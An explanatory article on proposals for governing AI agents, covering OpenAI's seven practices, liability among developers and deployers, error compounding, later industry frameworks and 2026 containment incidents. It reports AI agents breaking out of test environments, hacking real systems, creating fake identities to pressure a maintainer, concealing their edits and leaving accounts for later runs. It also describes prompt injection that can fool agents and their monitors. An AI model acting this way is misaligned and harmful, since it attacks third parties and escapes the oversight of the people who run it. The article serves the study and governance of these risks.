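# Proposals for Governing AI Agents since 2023

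## What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They act mainly in digital environments, where they browse websites, run code, send emails and buy things. Since 2023, AI companies, academics and think tanks have published proposals for governing these systems. Some set out good practice for the companies that build and run agents. Others call for new internet protocols or address how the law should treat software that acts on someone's behalf.

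A person who asks a chatbot how to bake a chocolate cake gets a recipe and does the rest. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, describes an agent that takes the same request, works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says that a chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also interacts directly with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site. Ordinary software can do that too, but it follows a fixed procedure, while an agent can work from instructions that leave most of the procedure open.

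### Agency as a matter of degree

No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems, and the people who write about governing them have mostly stopped looking for one. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
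- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and compiles the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then searches and decides which papers are relevant by itself. Many factory robots also run unattended for long stretches, but they are not agents in this sense because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

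Shavit and colleagues also treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree and split it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. The two lists only partly overlap.

| What varies between systems | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the method humans leave open | Underspecification | Adaptability, in part (coping with unexpected circumstances) |
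| How far the system acts without a human stepping in | Directness of impact | Independent execution |
| Whether it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective | Goal-directedness | Assumed for every agentic system |
| How far ahead its decisions reach | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity |
| How hard and how varied its goals are | No counterpart | Goal complexity |
| How complex its surroundings are | No counterpart | Environmental complexity |

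OpenAI's components give more weight to what a system can do. An AI that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess, and a system that answers questions about law and programming ranks above one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Shavit and colleagues say that a system's agenticness is distinct from how general its capabilities are, but their goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, so the distinction is hard to maintain. The choice of list could matter in practice. A narrow program that trades shares on its own would probably count as fairly agentic on the first list, because it pursues a numerical target and acts directly on the market, but rather less so on OpenAI's. Neither team set a threshold, so a regulator writing a rule for "agents" would still have to decide which systems count.

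A year later, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combined the four earlier characteristics into one definition. Under this definition, an AI system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting directly on the world, and the less people intervene or tell it how to do the task. An agent is a system with a fairly high degree of agency.

### How an agent is put together

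An AI agent is built around a model, which on its own only turns input into output. The model becomes an agent mostly through scaffolding, the surrounding software that structures calls to the model so that it can pursue a goal. AutoGPT, an early scaffolding program, gives a language model a high-level goal and has it repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

An agent acts through tools, which are outside systems such as a search engine, a shop or an email service. It often reaches them through an API, an interface made for software to use. In the cake errand, the model might write a request to search for flour. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, perhaps to put a bag in the shopping basket. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or something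 stops it. A memory system stores what the agent may need later, such as the user's address or the shops it has already tried.

One model can power millions of agents at once. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own user, history, memory and set of tools. Chan and colleagues (2025) compare instances to the running programs on a computer, each with its own process number. The distinction between model and instance matters for governance because two instances of the same model can behave differently, and one may deserve trust that the other does not. An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its task. These may be copies of itself that it calls through an API, or other systems it has trained or programmed.

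This design makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. A dishonest seller might add a line to a product description telling AI agents to also buy a gift card and email the code to a certain address. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that a second AI system monitoring the first would read the same planted text and might also follow it, and then nobody would learn of the attack. They expected hijacking to be a significant problem, but none of the white paper's seven practices covers how to secure agents against it.

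### One purchase, five parties

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the problem of responsibility with an example in which a user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Several parties stand behind that ticket. The developer built the model or another main part of the agent. The deployer operates the agent and offers it to users, which usually includes writing its standing instructions and connecting it to tools. The user gave this instance its goal. The airline is the tool or service provider, which operates an outside system that the agent acted through. A compute provider ran the hardware.

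The developer could have made the model more reliable, but it could reply that nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave in someone else's product, and that the deployer let the agent spend money without asking first. The deployer could have required the user's approval for each purchase, but it might say that the model made the mistake and that the user trusted a kind of product well known to be fallible to make purchases. The user could have withheld the credit card, but a shopping agent is not much use to someone who has to shop alongside it, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent before taking the money. The airline received a valid order with a valid payment and may have had no means of telling that software had placed it.

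Shavit and colleagues give the compute provider no role in this example. The provider could hardly have caught the error, because it supplies processing power and would not normally look at individual purchases. In principle, it could cut off a customer whose agents keep causing trouble. Chan and colleagues (2024) see a bigger role for compute providers when people run agents at large scale without a deployer.

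These roles overlap in real products. If a small software company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and servers, OpenAI is the developer and also, in the white paper's terms, a joint deployer with the small company. Definitions of the roles also differ. Shavit and colleagues assign the building of the system around the model to the deployer, while Chan and colleagues count whoever builds this scaffolding as a developer. Responsibility also depends on context. More of it may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, but on the company when it markets the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

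When any of several parties might have prevented a harm, each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have done anything. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They propose agreeing on a baseline of good practice for each party, so that after an accident one can ask who fell short of it. This seems right, but agreeing on the baseline is the hard part, and they leave it for later. In the cheesecake case, somebody has to decide whether a prudent deployer asks for approval of every purchase or only large ones.

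Chan and colleagues (2023) defended the word "agent" against the concern that it could shift blame from people to software. They argued that agency and responsibility are separate matters. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. Chan and colleagues also thought that avoiding the word was risky. Some scholars had written that the designers of computer systems control how those systems behave, but this is often untrue of systems that learn from data, and people who assume they have full control are less likely to notice when they are giving it up.

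### The risks that the proposals address

Most of the proposals respond to a few risks, which Chan and colleagues (2024) set out most fully. The basic risk is that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. Small error rates also compound over a long task. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, an agent will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

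Taking the human out also removes a limit on malicious use. A person who wants to do harm with a chatbot still needs the skill to carry out its advice, but a capable agent could supply the skill and do the work. Chan and colleagues worried in particular that agents that plan and run scientific experiments might help groups without expertise develop biological or chemical weapons.

Other harms are slow and diffuse. Suppose a company gives an agent the ongoing goal of recruiting the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the hiring decisions and later assesses how the new employees perform. If it is biased, the bias may go unnoticed for years, partly because the agent is assessing the people it chose. The worst of the bias may show up only when someone compares many companies that use such agents.

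Agents can also cause problems together that none of them would cause alone. Chan and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading programs fell into a feedback loop. Agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses, so that one flaw or attack affects many of them at once. Sub-agents make these problems harder to contain, because each one can also malfunction or come under attack, and stopping the original agent may leave its sub-agents running. When Chan and colleagues wrote, there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

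In 2024 this list was largely a forecast. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and much of their evidence came from related cases such as trading algorithms and voice-cloning scams.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents have become much more capable since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. In its original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real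 tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Even so, use of agents is growing fast. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published in June, reported just over 5 million weekly users of Codex, its agent for coding and office work. By August the number had reached 20 million, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Large companies are ahead of smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent.

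## OpenAI's 2023 white paper and its seven practices

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023 to start agreement on what prudent developers, deployers and users of agents should routinely do. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, because they think someone who has to answer for a harm will try to prevent it. They do not accept an AI system alone as the accountable party, although other scholars had proposed making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance.

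In the talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* the following April, Shavit (2024) recalled that Air Canada had tried to deny responsibility for a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount, and had lost the case. The stakes are higher when an agent can spend money. To find the practices, the team imagined an agent going wrong and asked what anyone could reasonably have done about it. The resulting practices are deliberately unsurprising. Shavit hoped that regulators could require them, insurers could write them into contracts, and courts could draw on them when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

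### Testing an agent before use

The first practice is evaluating whether an agent is suitable for its task. The deployer or the user should check that it works reliably in the conditions it will meet. One early deployer built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service. The deployer split the agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. When breaking down the whole task is too difficult, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with risky actions such as payments. Developers should also test, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

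Shavit and colleagues say agents are hard to test partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability per step and 100 steps, this gives the 37% mentioned earlier.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
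| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

Someone testing one step at a time could easily miss the problem. A step that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so an agent can pass all 100 tests and still fail most 100-step tasks. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time, and establishing that with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs per step without a failure.

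Real errors are not independent, though, and it is still unclear how much this matters. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate explained METR's early data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst found that failure rates seemed to fall as a task went on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that these data cannot establish whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same decline.

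Direct comparisons of short and long tasks are more informative. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software tasks, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single tasks. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted 41% success on 20-task chains, but the models achieved 74%. Both figures exclude groups with chains that no model could complete. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds at the early parts of a chain tends to succeed at the later ones.

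Zhao, by contrast, found that two open reasoning models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. Testing steps separately can therefore overestimate how reliable each one is within a longer task, even though multiplying step reliabilities can underestimate success on the whole task. The 37% is better read as an illustration of why long tasks are hard than as a forecast for deployers.

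Separate tests are also a poor measure of whether an agent notices its own mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting. The researchers also used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of these, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

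They also use a simple model to show why recovery matters. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending in permanent failure. An agent that never recovers gets through 100 steps without permanent failure about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of catching the error at each step, the figure rises to about 60%.

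Shavit and colleagues concede that good results on individual subtasks do not show whether an agent can chain those subtasks together. They see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Even this testing misses rare events, which they note also delayed self-driving cars.

### Limits, approvals and defaults

Because testing was immature, Shavit and colleagues expected deployers and users to rely on the second practice, constraining what an agent can do and requiring approval. The deployer sets most of these constraints. It can bar some actions, such as controlling weapons, and require the user's consent for others, such as a large irreversible payment. It can also make an agent pause at intervals until a human has reviewed its work.

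An approval protects the user only if the user understands the request. Someone who has to approve many actions will spend little time on each and end up approving them automatically. Shavit and colleagues mention minimum review times as a possible remedy but leave the question open. Deployers face a dilemma because each action they add to the approval list makes the user more likely to approve the others without checking them.

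Banning an action outright may not prevent it, since an agent that cannot buy things but can send email might persuade a person to make the purchase. Deployers can route an agent's contact with the outside world through channels they monitor, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could contain a highly capable agent.

The third practice, setting default behaviours, is mainly the developer's job, although a deployer can adjust the defaults through its standing instructions. Users won't want to explain all their preferences for a task as small as getting help with a cake, so the agent needs sensible assumptions, such as that users prefer not to spend money and that the least disruptive way to reach a goal is usually best. It should also ask what the user wants when it is unsure and the answer would affect its actions.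 Users could override many of these defaults, but Shavit and colleagues think agents may still need to refuse requests to cause deliberate harm.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" conceded that an agent that asks the user too many questions becomes tiresome and may collect private information. Knowing the user better does not guarantee good behaviour, because some models pander to the beliefs they think a user holds. A default against spending might have prevented the plane ticket purchase in the cheesecake example. But a shopping agent has to spend something, so its default would need to allow buying flour while blocking the purchase of a flight. Shavit also thought that a list of expected defaults should stay short if regulation or insurance depended on it.

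### Watching an agent at work

Under the fourth practice, legibility, the deployer shows the user what the agent is doing and why. This can include the reasoning a language model writes out before it acts, the data it receives from tools and a ledger of its actions. The ledger is less of a burden than approvals because the agent does not have to wait, but it suits actions the user can undo. Showing what the agent reads could also help the user spot attempts to manipulate it.

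Written reasoning that looks sensible can create a false sense of security. Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models sometimes did not rely on the reasoning they wrote. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards does not solve this, since it is likely to make up a justification. Even faithful reasoning can be too long to follow when an agent writes thousands of words per action. Future systems may also work better if they reason in a compressed form that people cannot read. Shavit and colleagues ask whether rules should require all agent reasoning, including messages between agents, to be in natural language.

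The fifth practice is automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system could read what the agent writes when the user cannot keep up. Either the deployer or the user can set it up. In 2024, Shavit found this the most promising practice. If the same model checks everything the agent writes, the running cost can double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss more, although recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly. Deployers that compete on price have an incentive to skimp on monitoring. Monitoring can also require the deployer to keep sensitive records, which might lead users to censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the same tools to control people.

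The monitor is also vulnerable to the same prompt injection as the agent. An audience member at Shavit's talk proposed letting users pick a monitor from a different company, and Shavit liked the idea. Such a monitor would probably catch some errors that two copies of one model share. It would be a weaker defence against deliberate attack. The white paper cites evidence that prompts which corrupt one language model can also corrupt others trained in similar ways.

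### Tracing an agent and stopping it

These measures will not prevent every harm, for instance when a criminal runs an agent to scam people. The sixth practice, attributability, is meant to deter such uses by making it likely that the harm can be traced to the user. Each agent instance would carry a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to its user and other accountability information. Shavit expected deployers to do most of this work. The agent could prove its identity by signing a message with a private key, supported by a system like the certificate authorities that verify websites' identities.

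People could still use agents anonymously, but a bank could refuse to deal with an unidentified agent. Shavit and colleagues concede that criminals would have strong incentives to spoof identities, as they already do with banks' identity checks. An identifier also would not help a victim who never interacts with the agent, such as a company hacked with code an agent helped write.

The seventh practice is interruptibility. The deployer makes sure the user can always stop the agent, either completely or for one kind of action, for example by withdrawing its access to a credit card. The shutdown should extend to any sub-agents, and the agent should not be able to prevent it.

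Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user shuts it down, those two will turn up for a meeting that isn't happening. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that notifies those already invited. More complicated tasks might need a second agent to clean up. Shavit acknowledged in the talk that some actions have no remedy, and thought that agents should generally avoid those. Stopping can also do more harm than carrying on, for instance when a faulty agent is assisting in a life-threatening emergency.

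If the user cannot or will not stop an agent, the deployer or the compute provider could, and they might share responsibility for continuing harm they could have stopped. To do this, they would need to know roughly what they are running, which creates another privacy problem. They might also trigger shutdowns automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall steeply.

Shavit and colleagues also consider agents that nobody can stop, either because society depends on them as it does on the electric grid or because they have copied themselves elsewhere. They propose deciding in advance how responsible developers, deployers and users will be for harm that occurs after they lose control of an agent, so that each has a reason to invest in keeping control.

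### What the white paper leaves out

The list's largest technical gap is the lack of a defence against hijacking. Approvals and spending limits can reduce the damage a hijacked agent does, but they do not stop an attacker from taking it over. Shavit said in the talk that the list also omits alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its users intend, because techniques were changing too fast for anyone to settle on a best practice.

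Shavit and colleagues do not recommend how to divide liability either. They distinguish their baseline from the legal "standard of care", the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person, and say only that the baseline could inform it. They also leave aside how to split duties between several companies that share one role. A court would need to answer many of the paper's more than thirty open questions, such as when a user who goes beyond an agent's intended use becomes responsible for the result. Without those answers, it is unclear which of the several parties that might have stopped the purchase of the plane ticket should pay for it.

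"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls its seven practices insufficient on their own for the systems of 2023, and even less adequate against catastrophic risks from more advanced systems. This caveat matters more now because people give agents much longer jobs.

### Four indirect impacts

Shavit and colleagues described four consequences of many people using agents at once, and expected society to need further measures to deal with them.

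An adoption race starts when competitors feel they cannot wait. Suppose a software company believes that a rival is using agents to write code without supervision. The code usually works but occasionally contains a serious security flaw. The company may copy its rival to avoid losing customers, and soon every firm is vulnerable, although each would have preferred to adopt agents more slowly. An agreed baseline could help, since a firm that tests its agents properly is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to do the same.

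As agents make more kinds of work routine enough to automate, some workers may lose their jobs and others may find that their skills are less scarce. Agents could also make small firms more productive by giving them expertise they could not otherwise afford, but large firms can run more agents and may have better data to train them on. Shavit and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

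Shifts in the balance between offence and defence are just as hard to foresee. Human staff can respond to cyberattacks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. That limit disappears if agents automate attacks more easily than defence, but security improves if agents make monitoring and response cheaper than attacks.

Correlated failures happen when many agents fail at the same time, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. A bank's loan chatbot might normally fail on 1% of applications, which a few employees handle by hand. If one day it fails on every application, lending stops. Because such days are rare, an employee who wants the bank to keep more staff in reserve will have trouble justifying the cost.

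### When a developer drafts the standard

OpenAI is itself a developer, so others might one day judge it by the practices it was proposing. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, sketches how such proposals can become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform standards, and the standards pass into legislation. An early draft can therefore have a lot of influence. Shavit and colleagues said they did not want to anchor the discussion, but it is difficult to publish the first list of seven practices without anchoring it somewhat.

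The seven practices place more responsibility on deployers than on developers. Only the practice on default behaviours falls mainly on the developer, and the white paper leaves out how to train a model safely. It explains that nobody could yet predict a model's behaviour from training choices, which was a fair reason in 2023. Even so, a court that used the paper as a standard would find many grounds to fault a small company that built an app on GPT-4, and few to fault OpenAI for how it trained GPT-4. OpenAI could still be faulted as a deployer of agents, and nothing in the paper suggests that the company chose these practices to protect itself.

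It makes sense to let developers write a first draft because they know the systems well, and in this case they were open about the weaknesses of every practice. Shavit and colleagues also announced research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on the impacts and safety of agents, and Shavit told an audience in 2024 that companies could not answer these questions alone.

But a company can loosen a standard it sets for itself. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). A critic in Tech Policy Press called a later OpenAI policy paper reputation management that pre-empts regulation. Outsiders can't easily establish motives, so it is more useful to ask what happens when a law relies on a document the developer wrote.

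Two Illinois bills took different approaches to the same problem in 2026, though they concerned catastrophic harm from the most advanced models rather than small errors such as a mistaken plane ticket. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that, under SB 3444, a developer with a public safety plan would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill included no way to enforce the plan. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

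In May, OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support the liability shield, and it endorsed the stronger SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The governor signed SB 315 in July. Under this law, developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish them and update them every year, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. The law also requires independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says distinguish it from similar laws in California and New York.

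An audit can only test a company against the standard as written, so the drafting still matters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice that industry helps to write and that leave companies considerable discretion. Developers probably have to be involved, because they have much of the relevant knowledge. The case for giving outsiders the final say is strongest where a stricter rule would cost the developer money, as with a rule on how reliable an agent must be before a deployer can let it spend money without asking.

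## Later developer frameworks and how the practices have fared

Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals, have published guidance on agents since the 2023 white paper. Their guidance includes most of the seven practices in some form. The biggest additions concern hijacking, which the white paper left unresolved, and agents' effects on people other than their users.

### What Google and Anthropic added

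In April 2024 Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues. They define an assistant as an agent that communicates in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. They treat alignment as a relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, whereas the white paper had mostly considered whether an agent does what its user wants. On this view, an assistant could be misaligned even when it obeys its user, for instance if the user asks it to spread rumours about a business rival. It could also be misaligned by favouring its developer, for instance if it keeps a lonely user chatting because the company earns more that way.

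The study covers a lot that the white paper omits, including emotional dependence on assistants that seem human and conflicts that might arise between many people's assistants. It is less useful to a deployer deciding when an agent should ask before paying for something.

In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), Google security engineers Díaz, Kern and Olive offer something closer to a design guide. They want every agent to have a clearly defined human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. They worry mostly about harmful actions and leaks of sensitive data, both of which prompt injection can cause. They propose two layers of defence. The first is conventional software that checks each action against fixed rules before it happens, and can block a purchase above a certain price or ask the user to confirm it. Planted text can't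 override these rules. A price limit would have stopped the plane ticket purchase in the cheesecake example, whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. The second layer relies on AI models, for example by training the agent to resist attacks and using another model to look for suspicious instructions. It can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but a clever attacker may fool it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* in August 2025. Its five principles are human control, transparency, alignment with users' values and expectations, privacy, and security. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, illustrates human control. By default it can read files freely but needs approval to change anything, and users can give it standing permission for routine tasks. Privacy gets more attention than in the white paper, which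 treated it largely as something monitoring could harm. Anthropic is concerned that an agent may carry information from one task into another and so reveal one department's secrets to another. The framework proposes nothing like the white paper's identifiers for tracing an agent to its user, and it does not discuss who should be responsible for harm.

### Which statements bind the company

None of these documents legally binds its publisher. The statements that do have legal force mostly concern much larger harms. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI is legally required to follow this one.

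The framework deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers in this area as exploratory, and the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Everyday mistakes by agents, such as buying an unwanted plane ticket, fall far below the threshold. These documents therefore leave approvals, defaults and monitoring voluntary for everyday agents, although a customer could require them in a contract.

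### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, gives the best overview of what companies reveal about their agents. It covers 30 publicly available agents with a high degree of agency that either attracted wide interest or came from prominent companies. For each agent, it recorded 45 items of information, mainly from public documents, about the agent's capabilities, the approvals it needed, how users could stop it and what safety testing the developer had disclosed.

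The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because the same model may be much more dangerous with access to a user's email. Some companies may have run tests that they did not publish. But a deployer who wants to follow the white paper's first practice, and check whether an agent suits its task, often has little published evidence to use.

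Companies and researchers also say more about what agents can do than about how to correct them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers, technical documents and governance sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring an agent's actions. Only six made clear when a person or a rule could step in, two described how to recover from a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose sources with a lot of technical detail, so a typical sample might look worse. They also measured only what was public.

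Companies that buy agents seem to want controls. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80% rated automated safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they asked what executives wanted rather than what their companies did. Their ten interviews also revealed a problem that the white paper's approvals would miss. An employee with access to patient records can build an agent that inherits this access, then share the agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the records.

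### How people supervise agents in use

The white paper warned that people who must approve many actions will stop checking them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

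Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. McCain and colleagues interpret this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems a sensible way to manage a competent agent, provided the user is watching, but usage data cannot show whether a user who did not interrupt was satisfied or was not paying attention.

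Anthropic reported in a March 2026 article on Claude Code's "auto mode" that users who keep the approval prompts accept 93% of requests. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a good agent should mostly ask to do reasonable things. Still, Anthropic was concerned enough about approval fatigue to build auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which actions can go ahead without the user. In effect, this replaces some of the white paper's second practice, human approval, with its fifth, automatic monitoring.

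McCain and colleagues also looked at agents that other companies had built on Claude. Of the actions they sampled, 73% had some form of human involvement and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the whole system around the agent, so the numbers are rough. If they are about right, deployers could reserve human approval for a small fraction of actions and ask people to check those carefully.

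### Failures in containment

In 2026, the behavior of the companies' own agents tested several of the practices. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its own records in response.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking exercises. The exercises' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet open. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

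Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the sandbox being set up correctly to constrain agents. Monitoring could have served as a backup, but for evaluations Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

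Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new rules. Testers should confirm that the sandbox is sealed, check that the exercise has a solution and monitor each run live. In their instructions, they should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because if the second statement turns out to be false, the model has a reason to suspect that everything it sees is simulated. Better wording may not be enough, because when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model available to selected partners, still attacked them.

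### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, had a more serious incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to find out what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

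In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The human review that stopped the code came from a volunteer project that had not been asked to take part in the test.

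AISI's sandbox protected its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, the agents had open internet access, so they could act outside the sandbox without breaking out. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In the white paper's terms, AISI was relying on default behaviours, which failed.

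AISI was also late to detect the unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July. It noticed on 28 July, when general security software flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring of each run and tighter network controls. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, so AISI is also adding checks that tasks are solvable.

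One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and it also left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. The white paper says that stopping an agent should also stop its sub-agents, but these were separate runs, connected only by what the first had left online. To deal with this kind of spread, whoever stops an agent also has to clean up what it left online, as AISI did with GitHub's help.

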